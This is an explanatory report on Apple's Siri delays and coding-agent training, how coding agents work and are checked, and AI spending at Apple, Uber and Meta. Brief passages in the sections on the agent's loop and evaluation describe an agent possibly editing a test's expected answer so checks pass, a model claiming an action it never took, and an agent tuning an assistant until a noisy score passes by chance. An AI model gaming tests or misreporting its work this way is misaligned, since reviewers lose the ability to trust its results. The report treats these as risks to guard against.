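Apple ended this division in December 2025. Giannandrea stepped down ahead of retiring in the spring, and Amar Subramanya arrived from Microsoft as vice president of AI, according to MacRumors' *Apple AI Chief John Giannandrea Retiring After Siri Delays* (2025). Subramanya had spent 16 years at Google, where he led engineering for its Gemini assistant. He took charge of Apple's models, machine-learning research, and AI safety and evaluation, and like Rockwell, he reported to Federighi.

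Employees continued to leave. MacRumors' *Apple Still Preparing Two New Versions of Siri as Some Employees Leave* (2026) reported in January that at least four AI researchers had left in recent weeks. Stuart Bowers, one of the most senior executives working on Siri, had also left to join Google DeepMind. Apple was then planning to release the delayed features in March or April.

### The Gemini agreement

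In January 2026 Apple and Google confirmed that Apple, which had spent years developing its own models, would use Google's Gemini models. The agreement runs for several years and covers the models and Google's cloud services, according to *Apple will use Google Gemini to power Siri* (Nusca, 2026). In a joint statement, the companies called Google's technology "the most capable foundation for Apple Foundation Models", the models behind Apple Intelligence.

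Apple also said its AI features would keep running on its devices and on Private Cloud Compute, its own servers for requests too demanding for a phone. It is unclear how this fits with the use of Google's cloud, but Apple may develop the models on Google's computers and answer users' requests on its own servers.

The agreement gave Apple a stronger model, but its engineers still had to connect the model to the user's messages and the actions of each app, and check that the whole system gave the right answer. Reports of another delay emerged in February. Some features planned for March would probably slip to May, and others to September, according to PYMNTS's *Apple Asks Judge to Toss Claims It Misled Investors*. The wait also held up a smart home display that Apple had designed around the new Siri. Apple had planned to sell it from the spring of 2025, then from March 2026. On 9 March Bloomberg's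 *Apple Postpones Smart Home Display Launch as It Waits for New AI* (2026) reported that Apple had postponed it again, until later in the year.

### What a course in AI coding could fix

By the time of the bootcamp report five weeks later, Apple had already addressed several causes of the failure by moving to V2, replacing Siri's managers and arranging to use Google's models. Training could help most with writing the remaining code. Extending one design across all of Siri takes a lot of ordinary programming, because each action needs a description the model can use, code that carries it out, and tests. If coding agents speed up that work, engineers who use them well could finish it sooner.

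Reliability is harder to improve this way. To get from 80% to 99%, a team must find which step failed in each bad answer, then fix the search, the description of an action or the model itself. An agent can write tools for this and may help find faults, but somebody must still decide what a correct answer is and whether the product is good enough to release. The 60 evaluators Apple kept at work were presumably doing much of that.

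Coding skill would not have settled the arguments over design either. Agents make it easier to build two versions and compare them, and an early comparison might have exposed V1's limits before Apple advertised it. But they also make it easier to change course again, which the former employees would not have wanted. And a course for programmers cannot replace researchers who know how to train language models.

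A lack of skill with coding agents is very unlikely to be why the Siri team missed its original date, since Claude Code had been out for less than two weeks when Apple announced the delay.

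## How programming with a coding agent works and what there is to learn

The bootcamp's curriculum is unpublished, so the best guide to what the engineers could have learned is the toolmakers' documentation. Anthropic and OpenAI explain how to work with Claude Code and Codex, and Apple explains how to use both companies' agents in Xcode. Apple added those agents to Xcode two months before the news of the bootcamp. Apple (2026) wrote in its announcement that they could search documentation, explore a project's files, and repeatedly build and fix an app. All three companies want people to use these tools more, so their warnings about what goes wrong are better evidence than their praise.

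### The agent's loop

A language model only produces text, so a coding agent also needs a program that turns some of that text into actions. When the model writes an instruction to open a file, the program opens the file, adds its contents to the text so far and runs the model again on the result. According to Anthropic, this cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer instead of another instruction.

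Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the agent's work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. The model chooses each action as it goes, based on the text so far, so answering a question about the code may take only some reading, while fixing a bug may take several rounds of edits and tests.

### One task from request to review

Suppose a user says "Move my three o'clock to Friday", and an assistant moves the meeting to midnight on Friday. The language model found the right meeting and called the action that moves events. But the user didn't give a new time, so the ordinary code behind that action defaulted to midnight.

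A programmer who types only "fix the calendar bug" leaves the agent to guess which bug. OpenAI's *Best practices* recommends that a request state the goal, the context, the constraints and the condition for being done. In this example, the goal is that an event keeps its start time and length when the user moves it by naming only a new day. For context, the programmer points to the folder of calendar actions and a log of the failed request. The constraint is that the agent must not change the code that creates events. The task is done when every existing calendar test passes, along with a new test that failed on the old code.

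The agent searches the folder and finds the line that sets the time to midnight. If the programmer has switched on plan mode, the agent reads files without editing them and proposes a change for approval. Here it proposes copying the time from the old event whenever the request has none. The programmer notices that the plan doesn't cover meetings that repeat every week, where the assistant could move one meeting or all of them. Someone who knows what users expect can settle that in a sentence, and settling it now takes less work than rewriting the code later. Planning takes time, and Anthropic's *Best practices* advises skipping it when one sentence could describe the whole change.

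The agent then edits the code and builds the app. The build fails because another file still uses the old version of the function. The error message goes into the text, the model writes a correction, and the next build succeeds. Then one of the old tests fails because all-day events have no start time to copy. The agent adds a case for these events, and all the tests pass.

The programmer still has to read the changes, which Xcode shows in a comparison view, according to Apple's *Writing code with intelligence in Xcode*. If the agent had changed the answer that the failing test expects, every test would have passed while all-day events stayed broken, and only someone who read the edited test would have noticed.

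In *Xcode, agents, and you*, a talk from WWDC 2026, two Apple engineers go through similar stages as they add a page of statistics to an app that tracks workouts. The agent explores the project, offers a choice of statistics during planning, fixes build errors and draws the page for the engineers to look at. One engineer then asks for tests. The agent writes twelve, all of which pass, and the engineer concludes that the page is reliable. That conclusion is too strong, because the agent wrote both the code and the tests. If it misunderstood which workouts to count, the tests probably repeat the mistake. The app was also small and new, unlike Siri.

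How much an agent can do alone still depends heavily on tests. Anthropic explains that the agent stops when the work looks done, so unless it has a check it can run, a person has to notice every mistake. The check can be a test suite, a build, a script that compares output with a known answer, or a screenshot. Programmers can also install a script that keeps the agent working until the check passes, although Claude Code stops after eight blocked attempts in a row. At a WWDC session for beginners, Apple engineers called an agent's ability to verify its own work a bigger change than faster code generation. A team with few automated tests will therefore get less from an agent, and could usefully spend part of a course writing more.

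### The context window and the instruction file

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The request, every file the agent opens, every test result and the model's own earlier output take up space in it. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists a window of one million tokens for its newer models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input. At Anthropic's rough estimate of four characters per token, a million tokens would hold about 100,000 lines of code with 40 characters each. Apple has not published the size of Siri's codebase, but after 15 years of development it is probably larger than that.

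Filling the context window is also a bad idea. Anthropic warns that models make more mistakes as it fills, and that a single debugging session can use tens of thousands of tokens. Near the limit, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary, which can lose detailed instructions from the beginning. In the calendar task, the summary might lose the instruction to leave the code for new events alone.

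Programmers therefore do better to start a new session for each task, and OpenAI lists using one long conversation per project among beginners' common mistakes. Within a task, OpenAI often prefers to stay in the same conversation because it preserves the reasoning so far. Anthropic advises starting again after two failed corrections, because the failed attempts stay in the context window and get in the way. Earlier reasoning helps only while it is sound, so the programmer has to judge whether it still is. For a long search, the programmer can ask for a subagent, which reads the files in a separate context window and returns a summary.

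A new session has a drawback, since the agent may have to work out again how the project is organised and how to build it. Programmers avoid this with an instruction file, a short text that the agent loads at the start of every session. Claude Code looks for a file called CLAUDE.md and Codex for one called AGENTS.md. OpenAI suggests including the layout of the project, the commands for building and testing, the team's conventions, any prohibitions and what counts as done. A file for the invented assistant might contain these lines:

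```
Calendar actions are in /actions/calendar.
Run their tests with: ./test calendar
Store every event time with its time zone.
Do not edit /generated. Run ./generate instead.
```

A coding agent needs the same facts about a codebase as a new colleague would, and some of them may be known only to people who have worked on the code for years. Siri's engineers were well placed to write these facts down, and leaked files show that Apple employees do write such instructions for agents. Anthropic warns that an agent may miss rules in a long file and suggests deleting every line that isn't needed to prevent a mistake. OpenAI suggests updating the file when the agent makes the same mistake twice. The model may not follow even a clear rule, so a team that must keep agents from changing a folder needs a script that blocks the edit.

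### What the task costs

Suppose the calendar task takes 30 steps, and the input at each step includes all the text from earlier ones. The first input is 20,000 tokens long and holds the request, the instruction file, the descriptions of the agent's tools and some code. Each step then adds 2,000 tokens, 500 that the model writes and 1,500 of file contents or test results. By the last step the input has reached only 78,000 tokens, but the 30 inputs add up to 1.47 million:

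30 × 20,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 29) = 1,470,000

For most everyday coding, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* recommends a cheaper model, Claude Opus 5.5. In October 2026, Opus 5.5 had a list price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those prices, the input would cost $5.88 and the 15,000 output tokens would cost $0.30, for a total of $6.18.

Caching makes the task much cheaper. Anthropic stores text that the model has already processed and charges $0.20 per million tokens when the next step reuses it, compared with $5 for new text. The 78,000 new tokens cost $0.39, the 1,392,000 reused ones $0.28 and the output $0.30, for a total of $0.97.

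The same calculation for other models uses Anthropic's and OpenAI's November list prices. It assumes that every model needs the same steps and number of tokens, and that Anthropic charges its usual extra 25% for storing text with Fable 5.2.

| Model | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $6.18 | $0.97 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $12.36 | $1.66 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $12.36 | $1.94 |
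| GPT-6.2 Sol | $3.09 | $0.48 |

Anthropic's example of a one-hour coding session costs 53 to 71 cents on an older model, but it assumes only 50,000 input tokens in total. Over 30 steps, that would be fewer than 1,700 tokens per step, hardly enough for one file and the agent's instructions, so the example probably understates what an hour with an agent costs. Pauses also add to the cost because Anthropic's cheapest storage lasts five minutes. A programmer who spends ten minutes reading a change before replying may pay up to 39 cents more in this case to store the whole text again.

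If 200 engineers each gave Opus 5.5 ten such tasks a day, Apple would pay about $1,940 a day at list price. A minute or two of an engineer's time probably costs as much as the calendar task, so the time engineers spend reading and checking the work would cost more than the agent. Larger jobs, with several agents running for hours, can cost many times more.

### What a course can teach

In the calendar task, the programmer does most of their work before the agent starts and after it stops. They first divide the task into pieces small enough for an agent to handle in one session and one person to review, such as keeping the time of a moved event or handling repeating meetings. These two pieces change the same code, so two agents working on them at once could overwrite each other's edits unless each has its own copy of the project.

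Repetitive work is easier to divide. When a change affects thousands of files, Anthropic suggests trying the agent on two or three, improving the instructions based on what goes wrong, and then running it on the rest. This method could suit work on the hundreds of actions in the new Siri.

Programmers who write their own code can settle many details as they type, so it takes practice to write a request that makes clear when the work is done. For larger features, Anthropic and OpenAI both suggest first asking the agent to interview the programmer. In Anthropic's version, the answers go into a written specification, which the agent implements in a new session. The interview can also bring out context that isn't in the files, such as a decision the calendar team made in a meeting.

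Reviewing is harder to teach, because the programmer has to understand code that a model wrote and judge whether it fits the rest of the product. Anthropic recommends asking the agent for evidence, such as test output, instead of accepting its statement that the tests passed. A second agent can also review the change without seeing the reasoning behind it. But an agent told to look for faults will usually report some even in sound work, and fixing all of them makes the code needlessly complicated. Programmers also lose attention, and Anthropic observes that by the tenth request for permission, people are just clicking through.

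Anthropic and OpenAI seem to disagree about when to interrupt an agent. Anthropic recommends correcting it as soon as it goes off track, while OpenAI counts watching every step as a beginner's mistake. Which advice applies depends largely on how well the programmer can check the agent's work. A programmer with good calendar tests can work on something else while the agent runs, but one without them should watch it closely. Actions the agent cannot undo need attention in either case. Claude Code, for example, can restore the files it edited but cannot reverse a change to a remote database.

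None of this takes weeks to explain. OpenAI writes that Codex often gives strong results with little preparation, and experienced programmers already know how to divide work and review code. A course of several weeks makes more sense if the engineers spent most of it using agents on their own parts of Siri, adding missing tests and instruction files. Some of the training time would then have benefited Siri, so the project would have lost less work than the number of absent engineers suggests. Nobody has reported whether Apple organised it that way.

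### Why an assistant is harder to check

The repaired calendar code gives the same result every time. If it receives an event at 3 pm on Tuesday and the instruction "Friday", it returns 3 pm on Friday. The language model that calls this code is less consistent, because the software running it usually picks each token partly at random from several likely ones. The same spoken request might move the meeting one time and create a second meeting the next. Apple's *Meet the Evaluations framework* says that app developers therefore need evaluations in addition to unit tests, which check a small piece of code against a known answer.

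Developers have to define a correct result before running an evaluation. *Create robust evaluations for agentic apps* (Wong and Murray, 2026) recommends checking which actions the model calls, with what details and in what order. For the calendar request, the assistant must look up the three o'clock meeting before moving it, choose the right Friday, and not create a new event. Developers who read only the assistant's reply would miss some failures, because a model can write that it moved a meeting when it didn't.

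A score can also rise without the product getting better. Apple's engineers demonstrate this with an app that labels books based on a reader's review. They wanted three to eight labels per book at least 80% of the time. When they put that range into the model's instructions, every book passed, but each now had exactly eight labels. They then had a second language model grade the quality of the labels. It gave three points out of four to a set that described *Alice in Wonderland* as a "whodunit", so the engineers had to rewrite the grading instructions. When Wong and Murray enlarged the test set for the same app from 13 reviews to 100, the quality scores fell.

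Larger test sets still leave room for chance. Suppose the old version of an assistant answers 960 of 1,000 requests correctly, and the new version answers 970 of another 1,000. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would typically vary by chance, is:

√(0.96 × 0.04 / 1,000 + 0.97 × 0.03 / 1,000) ≈ 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points

The gain of one point is 1.2 times the standard error. Two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 22% of the time, so this test does not show that either version is better. By the usual statistical standard, a team would need about 5,300 requests per version to detect a real gain of this size four times out of five.

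Giving both versions the same 1,000 requests can help evaluators because they can look at just the ones whose results changed. Suppose the new version fixes ten requests, all about moving meetings, and breaks none. If each change were equally likely to be a fix or a failure, all ten would go in the same direction only once in 512 times, so the improvement is almost certainly real. A version that fixed 35 requests and broke 25 would also raise the total by ten, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time, and 25 requests that used to work would now fail.

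Chance also makes such a score a poor check for an agent to run by itself. An assistant that is right 75% of the time will score 80 or more on 100 new requests about 15% of the time. An agent that keeps changing the assistant until it scores 80 has a better than even chance of succeeding within five tries, even if none of the changes help.

Apple has not said how the 60 people it planned to keep on evaluation divide their work. If each judged one answer a minute, they could get through 5,300 answers in about an hour and a half. A model can grade faster, but people still have to choose the requests, decide what the right answers are and check the grading. Coding agents could add to the evaluators' work, because developers who produce new versions faster need them compared more often. This would be a good reason to keep as many evaluators as developers working during the bootcamp, although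 the approaching June preview may have been reason enough.

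## How other teams at Apple came to use Claude Code

Calling the Siri team a "laggard inside Apple" compares it with Apple's other teams, but Apple has published nothing about how much those teams use coding agents. The available information comes from unnamed employees and two files that Apple released by mistake. In 2023, the company was still telling staff to avoid such tools.

### The limits of 2023

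In May 2023 the Wall Street Journal, citing an internal document and people at the company, reported that Apple was restricting the use of ChatGPT and similar tools for fear that staff would upload confidential information. Apple also asked employees not to use GitHub Copilot. Fortune (2023) wrote that the limits applied to "some workers", while *Apple restricts use of OpenAI's ChatGPT for employees* (2023), a Reuters story carried by Inquirer Technology, described them as covering employees in general. Reuters added that Apple was developing its own similar technology.

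Apple had reason to worry about completion tools such as Copilot, which sent the code around the cursor to another company's computers, where the model ran. A coding agent sends far more. By the end of the calendar task, it had sent roughly 300,000 characters of code, instructions and test results. An outside agent is therefore a bigger risk than Copilot was for a company that keeps its products secret until it presents them.

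Nobody has reported when Apple relaxed these limits, or whether it ever formally withdrew them.

### Claude in Xcode

Apple's public use of Claude began with Xcode. BeInCrypto's *Apple Is Using Claude Inside the Company Workflow, Leaked Documents Show* reports that Apple confirmed support for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model in Xcode 26 in September 2025. It also reports that Apple added the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, to Xcode 26.3 in February 2026 so that Claude could work there as a coding agent.

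All this is for outside developers who make apps for Apple's devices, so it is little evidence of what Apple's own staff use. Amazon, for example, sells access to Claude through its cloud service, but it barred its own engineers from using Claude Code and Codex because it wanted to improve its own agent, Kiro. It had lifted that ban by 7 May 2026, according to Orosz (2026) in *The Pulse*, a newsletter about the software industry.

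The agent in Xcode also differs slightly from Claude Code. In *Claude Agent component updates*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer complained that Xcode 26.6 and a test version of Xcode 27 both installed version 2.1.175 of the agent. The same computer already had version 2.1.202 of Claude Code. Claude stopped working in Xcode because the gateway connecting the developer's organisation to Claude needed at least version 2.1.198. The shared numbering suggests that the agent and Claude Code are largely the same software and that Xcode's copy is some weeks behind. Engineers who want the newest features, at Apple or elsewhere, have a reason to run Claude Code directly.

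### Claude on Apple's own servers

The first strong sign that Apple's staff relied on Claude came shortly after Apple and Google confirmed their Gemini agreement in January 2026. Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, told the technology talk show TBPN that "Apple runs on Anthropic at this point." He said Apple used Anthropic for much of its product development and many of its internal tools, and ran custom versions of Claude on its own servers (Christoffel, *Apple ‘runs on Anthropic,’ says Mark Gurman*).

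This arrangement would remove most of the worry from 2023, since the files an agent opened would stay on Apple's computers. It may be why Apple allowed agents, though nobody has confirmed this.

Gurman has many sources inside Apple, so his remark is good evidence that Claude was well established there before the bootcamp. It is much weaker evidence about how much programmers used it. He spoke in an interview, gave no number of users and did not mention Claude Code. "Internal tools" could include a chatbot that answers questions about company documents.

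Apple had also considered Anthropic as the supplier for Siri. According to Christoffel, the talks failed because Anthropic wanted several billion dollars a year, with fees that could double over time, while Google reportedly asked for about one billion. So Siri's engineers built a product on Gemini while colleagues elsewhere at Apple worked with Claude. Companies buy the model inside a product separately from the model that helps to write it, so this difference doesn't mean the Siri team was behind.

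### The files in the Apple Support app

On 30 April 2026, two weeks after the news of the bootcamp, Apple released version 5.13 of Apple Support, its customer help app. Aaron Perris, an analyst who examines Apple's software, unpacked the app and found two instruction files for Claude Code, both called CLAUDE.md. Apple removed them in version 5.13.1. Tsai's *Claude at Apple* (2026), a blog post of 1 May, already mentions that update, so the files were public for about a day.

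BeInCrypto describes the files' contents from screenshots. The first file covered the app's chat feature, which combines an AI system, Juno, with live human agents. It defined three roles for directing messages (client, agent and assistant), presumably the customer, the Apple employee and Juno. It also named two settings, JUNO_ENABLED and DEV_BUILD, that control which code goes into each build of the app, and referred to an entry in Apple's internal bug tracker. The second file documented SAComponents, a shared library of interface parts for several Apple platforms, including the Vision Pro headset. According to the file, the library keeps the interface separate from the business logic and supports both of Apple's toolkits for building interfaces.

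Juno, an AI system in the app, talks to customers, while Claude Code is an AI tool for the programmers who build the app. *Apple's App Leaks Claude.md*, on besthub.dev, confused the two when it described the files as revealing an entire AI system built with Claude Code. An instruction file shows that somebody prepared a project for the agent, but not how much of the code the agent wrote. A setting called JUNO_ENABLED suggests that the team could build the app without Juno.

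Tsai asked why these files were being copied into the app. Most likely, a build setting copies everything in a folder, so a new text file goes out to customers unless someone excludes it. The mistake was small and common, and the files' contents were not very sensitive.

The files show that at least one Apple team outside Siri had set up its code for Claude's agent by the end of April. The reference to a bug entry suggests real use, because a programmer only trying out the tool would have had little reason to record a particular fault. The team may have used Claude Code itself or the agent in Xcode. It is unknown how many of its engineers did so, how often, or since when. Siri's code could just as well contain a hidden file of the same kind.

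### The $300 allowance

Wccftech's *Apple Is Now Penalizing Its Internal Teams That Don’t Use Enough AI* (2026) appeared on 13 April, two days before the bootcamp report, and relied on a single anonymous post. The post was about Apple's global sourcing staff, who buy parts and services, rather than its engineers. Over the previous few weeks, the sourcing staff had supposedly received a daily budget of up to $300 for Claude. The article's writer, Saleem, added that "backfill requests" increasingly depended on a team's use of AI, and that Apple was more likely to refuse requests from teams that left most of their budget unspent.

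A backfill request is a request to replace someone who has left. A manager who refuses one may be punishing the team for ignoring AI, or may think the team could manage with fewer people if it used the tools it already had. The effect on the team is much the same, but only the first is a penalty. The headline described the refusals as a penalty and applied the claim to Apple's "internal teams" instead of just the purchasing staff.

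Other sites moved further from the post. Gamereactor's *Rumour* correctly labelled the story as a rumour, but it dropped the word "backfill" and wrote only of "request denials", so readers could not tell what the teams were asking for. thegeek.games' *Is Apple Penalizing Its Internal Teams for Not Using Enough AI?* supplied its own answer, that Apple was refusing requests for extra tokens. This makes little sense, because a team that leaves most of its tokens unused doesn't need more.

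Saleem compared the $300 daily allowance with Anthropic's estimate that Claude Code typically costs $100 to $200 per developer per month. Over 21 working days, the allowance comes to $6,300, at least 31 times the estimate. He took this as a sign of how hard Apple was pushing AI, but the allowance is a maximum, and staff may spend less. At the October prices used earlier, $300 would pay for about 300 tasks like the calendar repair, more than any engineer could review in a day.

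Better evidence on the figure came in November, when Gurman reported for Bloomberg that Apple was cutting these allowances. *Apple Cuts Engineer AI Caps to US$200 a Day* (Quintet, 2026) gives the fullest account. In October, Apple had lowered the daily limit for some engineers from $300 to $200, and it was planning further cuts that could take some engineering teams down to $100. Many groups outside engineering already had a $100 limit, which Apple had considered reducing to $25 for some of them.

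| Who | Daily limit | When | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing staff | up to $300 | April 2026 | An anonymous post, reported by Wccftech |
| One unnamed employee | over $200 | by 1 May 2026 | A friend's comment, quoted by Tsai |
| Some engineers | $300, then $200 | before and after the October cut | Bloomberg's sources, in Quintet |
| Many groups outside engineering | $100 | November 2026 | Bloomberg's sources, in Quintet |

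At least some engineers at Apple therefore had a $300 limit, at least until October. Purchasing staff are less likely to have had it, since by November many groups outside engineering were allowed only a third as much. The April post could still be right if Apple set higher limits in the spring or made an exception for that team.

Nothing in the November report supports the claim about penalties. Some employees told Bloomberg that few people had been using the full $300, and Apple's only reported response was to lower the limit. Staff who need more must now ask senior leadership for an exemption, so heavy users are the ones who have to justify their use. Apple may have changed its policy in between, because John Ternus became chief executive on 1 September and has been cutting costs. Apple still wants staff to use AI more, according to Bloomberg's text in Deccan Chronicle, *Apple Cuts Employee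 Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026). Apple did not answer Kobie's questions about the cuts (*Apple set to cap employee AI use amid rising costs*, 2026).

The sums are small for a company of Apple's size. If 10,000 engineers had each spent the full $300 a day for 230 days, the bill would have been $690 million, or about 0.9% of Apple's $75.5 billion in operating expenses in its 2026 financial year. The real figure was probably far lower. Some employees saw the cuts as a sign of wider savings and worried about layoffs. That seems a more natural explanation than a crisis over the cost of tokens.

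By November staff had access to ChatGPT and Gemini as well as Claude, and Apple was directing some teams to cheaper models or to models that run on their own devices. Apple may also want its own agent. *Job posting seemingly confirms Apple is working on its own AI agent* (Washenko, 2026) reported on 20 November that the company was hiring a senior engineering manager to build "capable, reliable and safe" agentic tools for coding and other tasks. If Apple's own programmers used such an agent, the company would pay outside suppliers less and have less reason to worry about leaks. The posting doesn't show how far the work has progressed.

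### How well "laggard" is supported

Other teams at Apple were almost certainly using Claude by April 2026. The Information's sources described large budgets for Claude Code, and Gurman had said much the same about Claude in January. The Support app files, which anyone could inspect, back up both accounts. The November report adds detail, but it also comes from Gurman and describes a later period.

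It is much less clear how heavily those teams used it. Large budgets don't prove heavy use, and employees' accounts that few people reached the limit suggest that many engineers elsewhere in Apple were not using agents all day either.

Nobody has published the Siri team's budget, the share of its engineers who used an agent, or the date they got access. If Apple gave them Claude Code later than other teams, the delay was management's decision rather than a failing of the engineers. Siri's code could also be part of the reason. It is old, and agents help less where automated tests are scarce, although nobody outside Apple knows how well Siri's code is tested.

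The bootcamp itself is some evidence that Siri's engineers were behind in AI coding, because managers rarely take so many people off a project to teach them something they already do well. It would be stronger evidence if other Apple teams were known to have had no such training. But reporters watch Siri more closely than almost any other group at Apple, so a similar course for the Calendar app's engineers might never have made the news.

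The Siri team may well have been behind its colleagues in using Claude Code in April, but the lag was probably also short, a matter of months, because few programmers anywhere knew how to use it a year earlier. Most professional developers were still not using it at work in January 2026, so a Siri engineer who had not started by then was not unusual.

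## How Uber and Meta got their engineers to use AI

The share of Uber developers using Claude Code rose from 32% in December 2025 to 63% by February 2026, according to Orosz's *What will the Staff Engineer role look like in 2027 and beyond?* (2026). Uber had given its engineers the tool, encouraged them to use AI as much as possible and ranked them by how much they used it. Meta made AI part of its performance reviews, and one of its employees built a similar ranking. Engineers at both companies used AI heavily as a result, and by June both companies were trying to limit the cost.

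### How quickly Uber's engineers took up agents

Uber released Claude Code to its engineers in December 2025, according to Futuriom's *Uber Streamlines Backend Services But Pays a Price* (2026). About a third of them used it that month, so either they took it up within weeks or some had access before the release.

Futuriom also says use jumped from 32% in February to 84% in March, which makes the growth look more sudden than it was. In the figures Uber gave Orosz, the 32% is Claude Code's share in December. The 84% covers users of any coding agent, including developers who make more requests to an agent in their code editor than to code completion. Even so, Claude Code's share at Uber nearly doubled in about two months. In January, JetBrains Research found that its share among professional developers worldwide was only 18%.

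Sources disagree about how many people this was. Orosz's *How Uber uses AI for development* (2026) says Uber has almost 3,000 technical staff, while the IET, a British engineering institution, says it has 5,000 engineers. Based on those figures, between 1,900 and 3,150 people were using Claude Code by February.

The share of Uber's code that the agents wrote is harder to determine. Orosz reported that AI wrote 31% of it, but withdrew the figure two days later because one of Uber's tools had a bug. In May, Uber's chief executive said that autonomous agents built about 10% of the code, according to *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026). By late August, agents accounted for more than 70% of pull requests (code changes submitted for review), according to *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale*, by Uber engineer Medisetty (2026). These two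 figures probably count different things, because Medisetty includes agents that engineers run on their own computers.

### A year's budget in four months

In April 2026 Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that "the budget I thought I would need is blown away already". Reports differ on which budget he meant. The Information described it as the full year's AI budget, and Angelo as the budget for AI coding tools. Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) calls it the IT budget, which would be far larger, and later the AI budget.

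Uber spent a year's AI budget in four months, three times as fast as planned, partly because of a bad forecast. Willison (2026), in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, points out that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have known how popular coding agents would become.

Andrew Macdonald, Uber's chief operating officer, said in May that he could not connect the rising use of Claude Code with an increase in useful features for customers. "That link is not there yet," he said, though he acknowledged that Uber might be releasing more. He also said that the company would have to start weighing the cost of tokens against the cost of staff.

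On 2 June, Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) reported that Uber had limited each employee to $1,500 a month per coding tool, so someone who reached the limit on Claude Code could still spend $1,500 on Cursor. *TokenBudgeting* (Huang, Brookhart and Patel, 2026) reports that Uber considers requests to exceed the limit case by case. The limit comes to about $71 per working day for each tool, less than a quarter of the $300 that some Apple engineers had.

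If 200 engineers each spent Uber's monthly limit of $1,500 on one tool, the total would be $3.6 million a year. The Siri team's budget is unknown, so this figure gives only a sense of scale.

### How Uber steadied the bill

Medisetty reports that the number of Uber employees using agents each week grew sevenfold between February and August, and their requests grew 9.4-fold. Most of the new users must have come from outside engineering, because most engineers already used agents in February. Total spending stayed roughly level from April, or from May according to the summary of a later talk, QCon San Francisco's *Running Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (2026).

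Uber's bill had stopped rising but was still large. If Uber used up its annual budget by the end of April and kept spending at April's rate, it would spend at least three times that budget by the end of December. This assumes that Medisetty's total and the original budget cover the same tools.

Uber made many of the savings centrally, without asking engineers to work differently. It gave well-defined subtasks to cheaper models and summarised long sessions at 400,000 tokens, even when the model could take a million. It also stored the text of each session for an hour instead of five minutes, because engineers often left sessions idle for more than five minutes. Anthropic charges 2 times its normal input price to store text for an hour and 1.25 times to store it for five minutes. If an engineer pauses once for between five minutes and an hour, the shorter storage costs 2.5 times the normal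 price, because Uber has to pay to store the same text twice. The longer storage costs 2.1 times, including the small charge for reusing the text.

Uber also made it easier for agents to find information by building a searchable map of its code, data and past incidents. In one example, an agent with the map found the right data table in 38 seconds, while the same model without it took 20 minutes and gave a wrong answer. Uber chose the example, so it shows the map at its best, but it suggests that engineers who struggle with agents may sometimes need better tools more than better training.

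Uber also teaches engineers while they work. A counter shows what their sessions cost, and alerts go out at 50%, 80% and 100% of expected spending. A separate program checks each person's sessions for 16 wasteful habits, such as using an expensive model for a simple job, and suggests a remedy for each. Medisetty describes a single spending level for all the tools engineers use directly, "not per-tool budgets", so Uber may have dropped the $1,500 limit in its original form over the summer.

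These lessons usefully draw on the engineer's own work, but they are mostly about cost, so an engineer could correct all 16 habits and still accept bad code.

### Meta's token ranking

Meta first pressed its staff to use AI through performance reviews. It told them in 2025 that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" the following year, and in January 2026 it introduced bonuses of 200% or more for the highest performers. An employee then ranked the 250 people, out of more than 85,000, who used the most tokens. The ranking was called "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's Claude, and included titles such as "Token Legend", according to Munis (2026) in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*.

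Employees on the ranking used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and the top user alone used about 281 billion. Some staff ran agents for hours to raise their totals. The Star's *More! More! More! Tech workers max out their AI use*, a reprinted New York Times column, quotes an estimate that one agent running continuously uses 700 million tokens a week. At that rate, the top user's total equals the usage of about 94 agents running continuously for a month, and one person could have read only a tiny part of what they produced.

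Estimates of the cost of Meta's 60 trillion tokens vary widely. *‘Tokenmaxxing’ as a weird new trend* put it at $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, or about $15 per million tokens, though Orosz thought discounts could bring it closer to $100 million. Munis priced the top user's tokens at $5 per million, or $1.4 million in total. At that rate, the whole company's use would cost about $300 million. The price per token would be much lower if the count included stored text that agents reused. At the average price of the calendar repair described earlier, with caching, 60 trillion tokens would cost about $39 million. Meta later forecast billions of dollars in costs for 2026, so the lowest estimate is probably too low.

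Engineers at Meta told Orosz that many colleagues ran an agent that used huge numbers of tokens and achieved little. They said people at the top of the ranking produced throwaway work, which their colleagues could see because the company let staff read one another's prompts. One engineer blamed some service outages on careless use of AI. These accounts come from a few unnamed people, but the top user's total is so large that the complaint about waste is easy to believe.

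The ranking disappeared within two days of The Information's report on it in April. A notice on the page said that someone had shared its data outside the company, and Meta told Fortune that the employee had closed the ranking without being asked. Meta continued to count software engineers' token use on a separate, official dashboard.

Another engineer speculated that Meta had wanted the heavy use all along, since records of people working with agents could help train its own coding model. A later report gives a reason to doubt this. In June, The Information described internal guidelines that limited how one Meta division used Claude Code and Codex, because the company feared that output from those tools would get into its training data and cause disputes with its suppliers.

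### From "no limit" to budgets

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had defended heavy spending on tokens, saying that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on them and was five to ten times as productive. "It's like, this is easy money," he said. "Keep doing it. No limit." But one outstanding engineer is poor evidence for a company-wide policy, and Munis reports no measurements behind Bosworth's estimate.

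In an April memo, Bosworth told staff not to use AI tools for their own sake. He added that "token usage alone is not a measure of impact of any kind", according to The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing*. By then, Meta had used 73.7 trillion tokens in just over 30 days.

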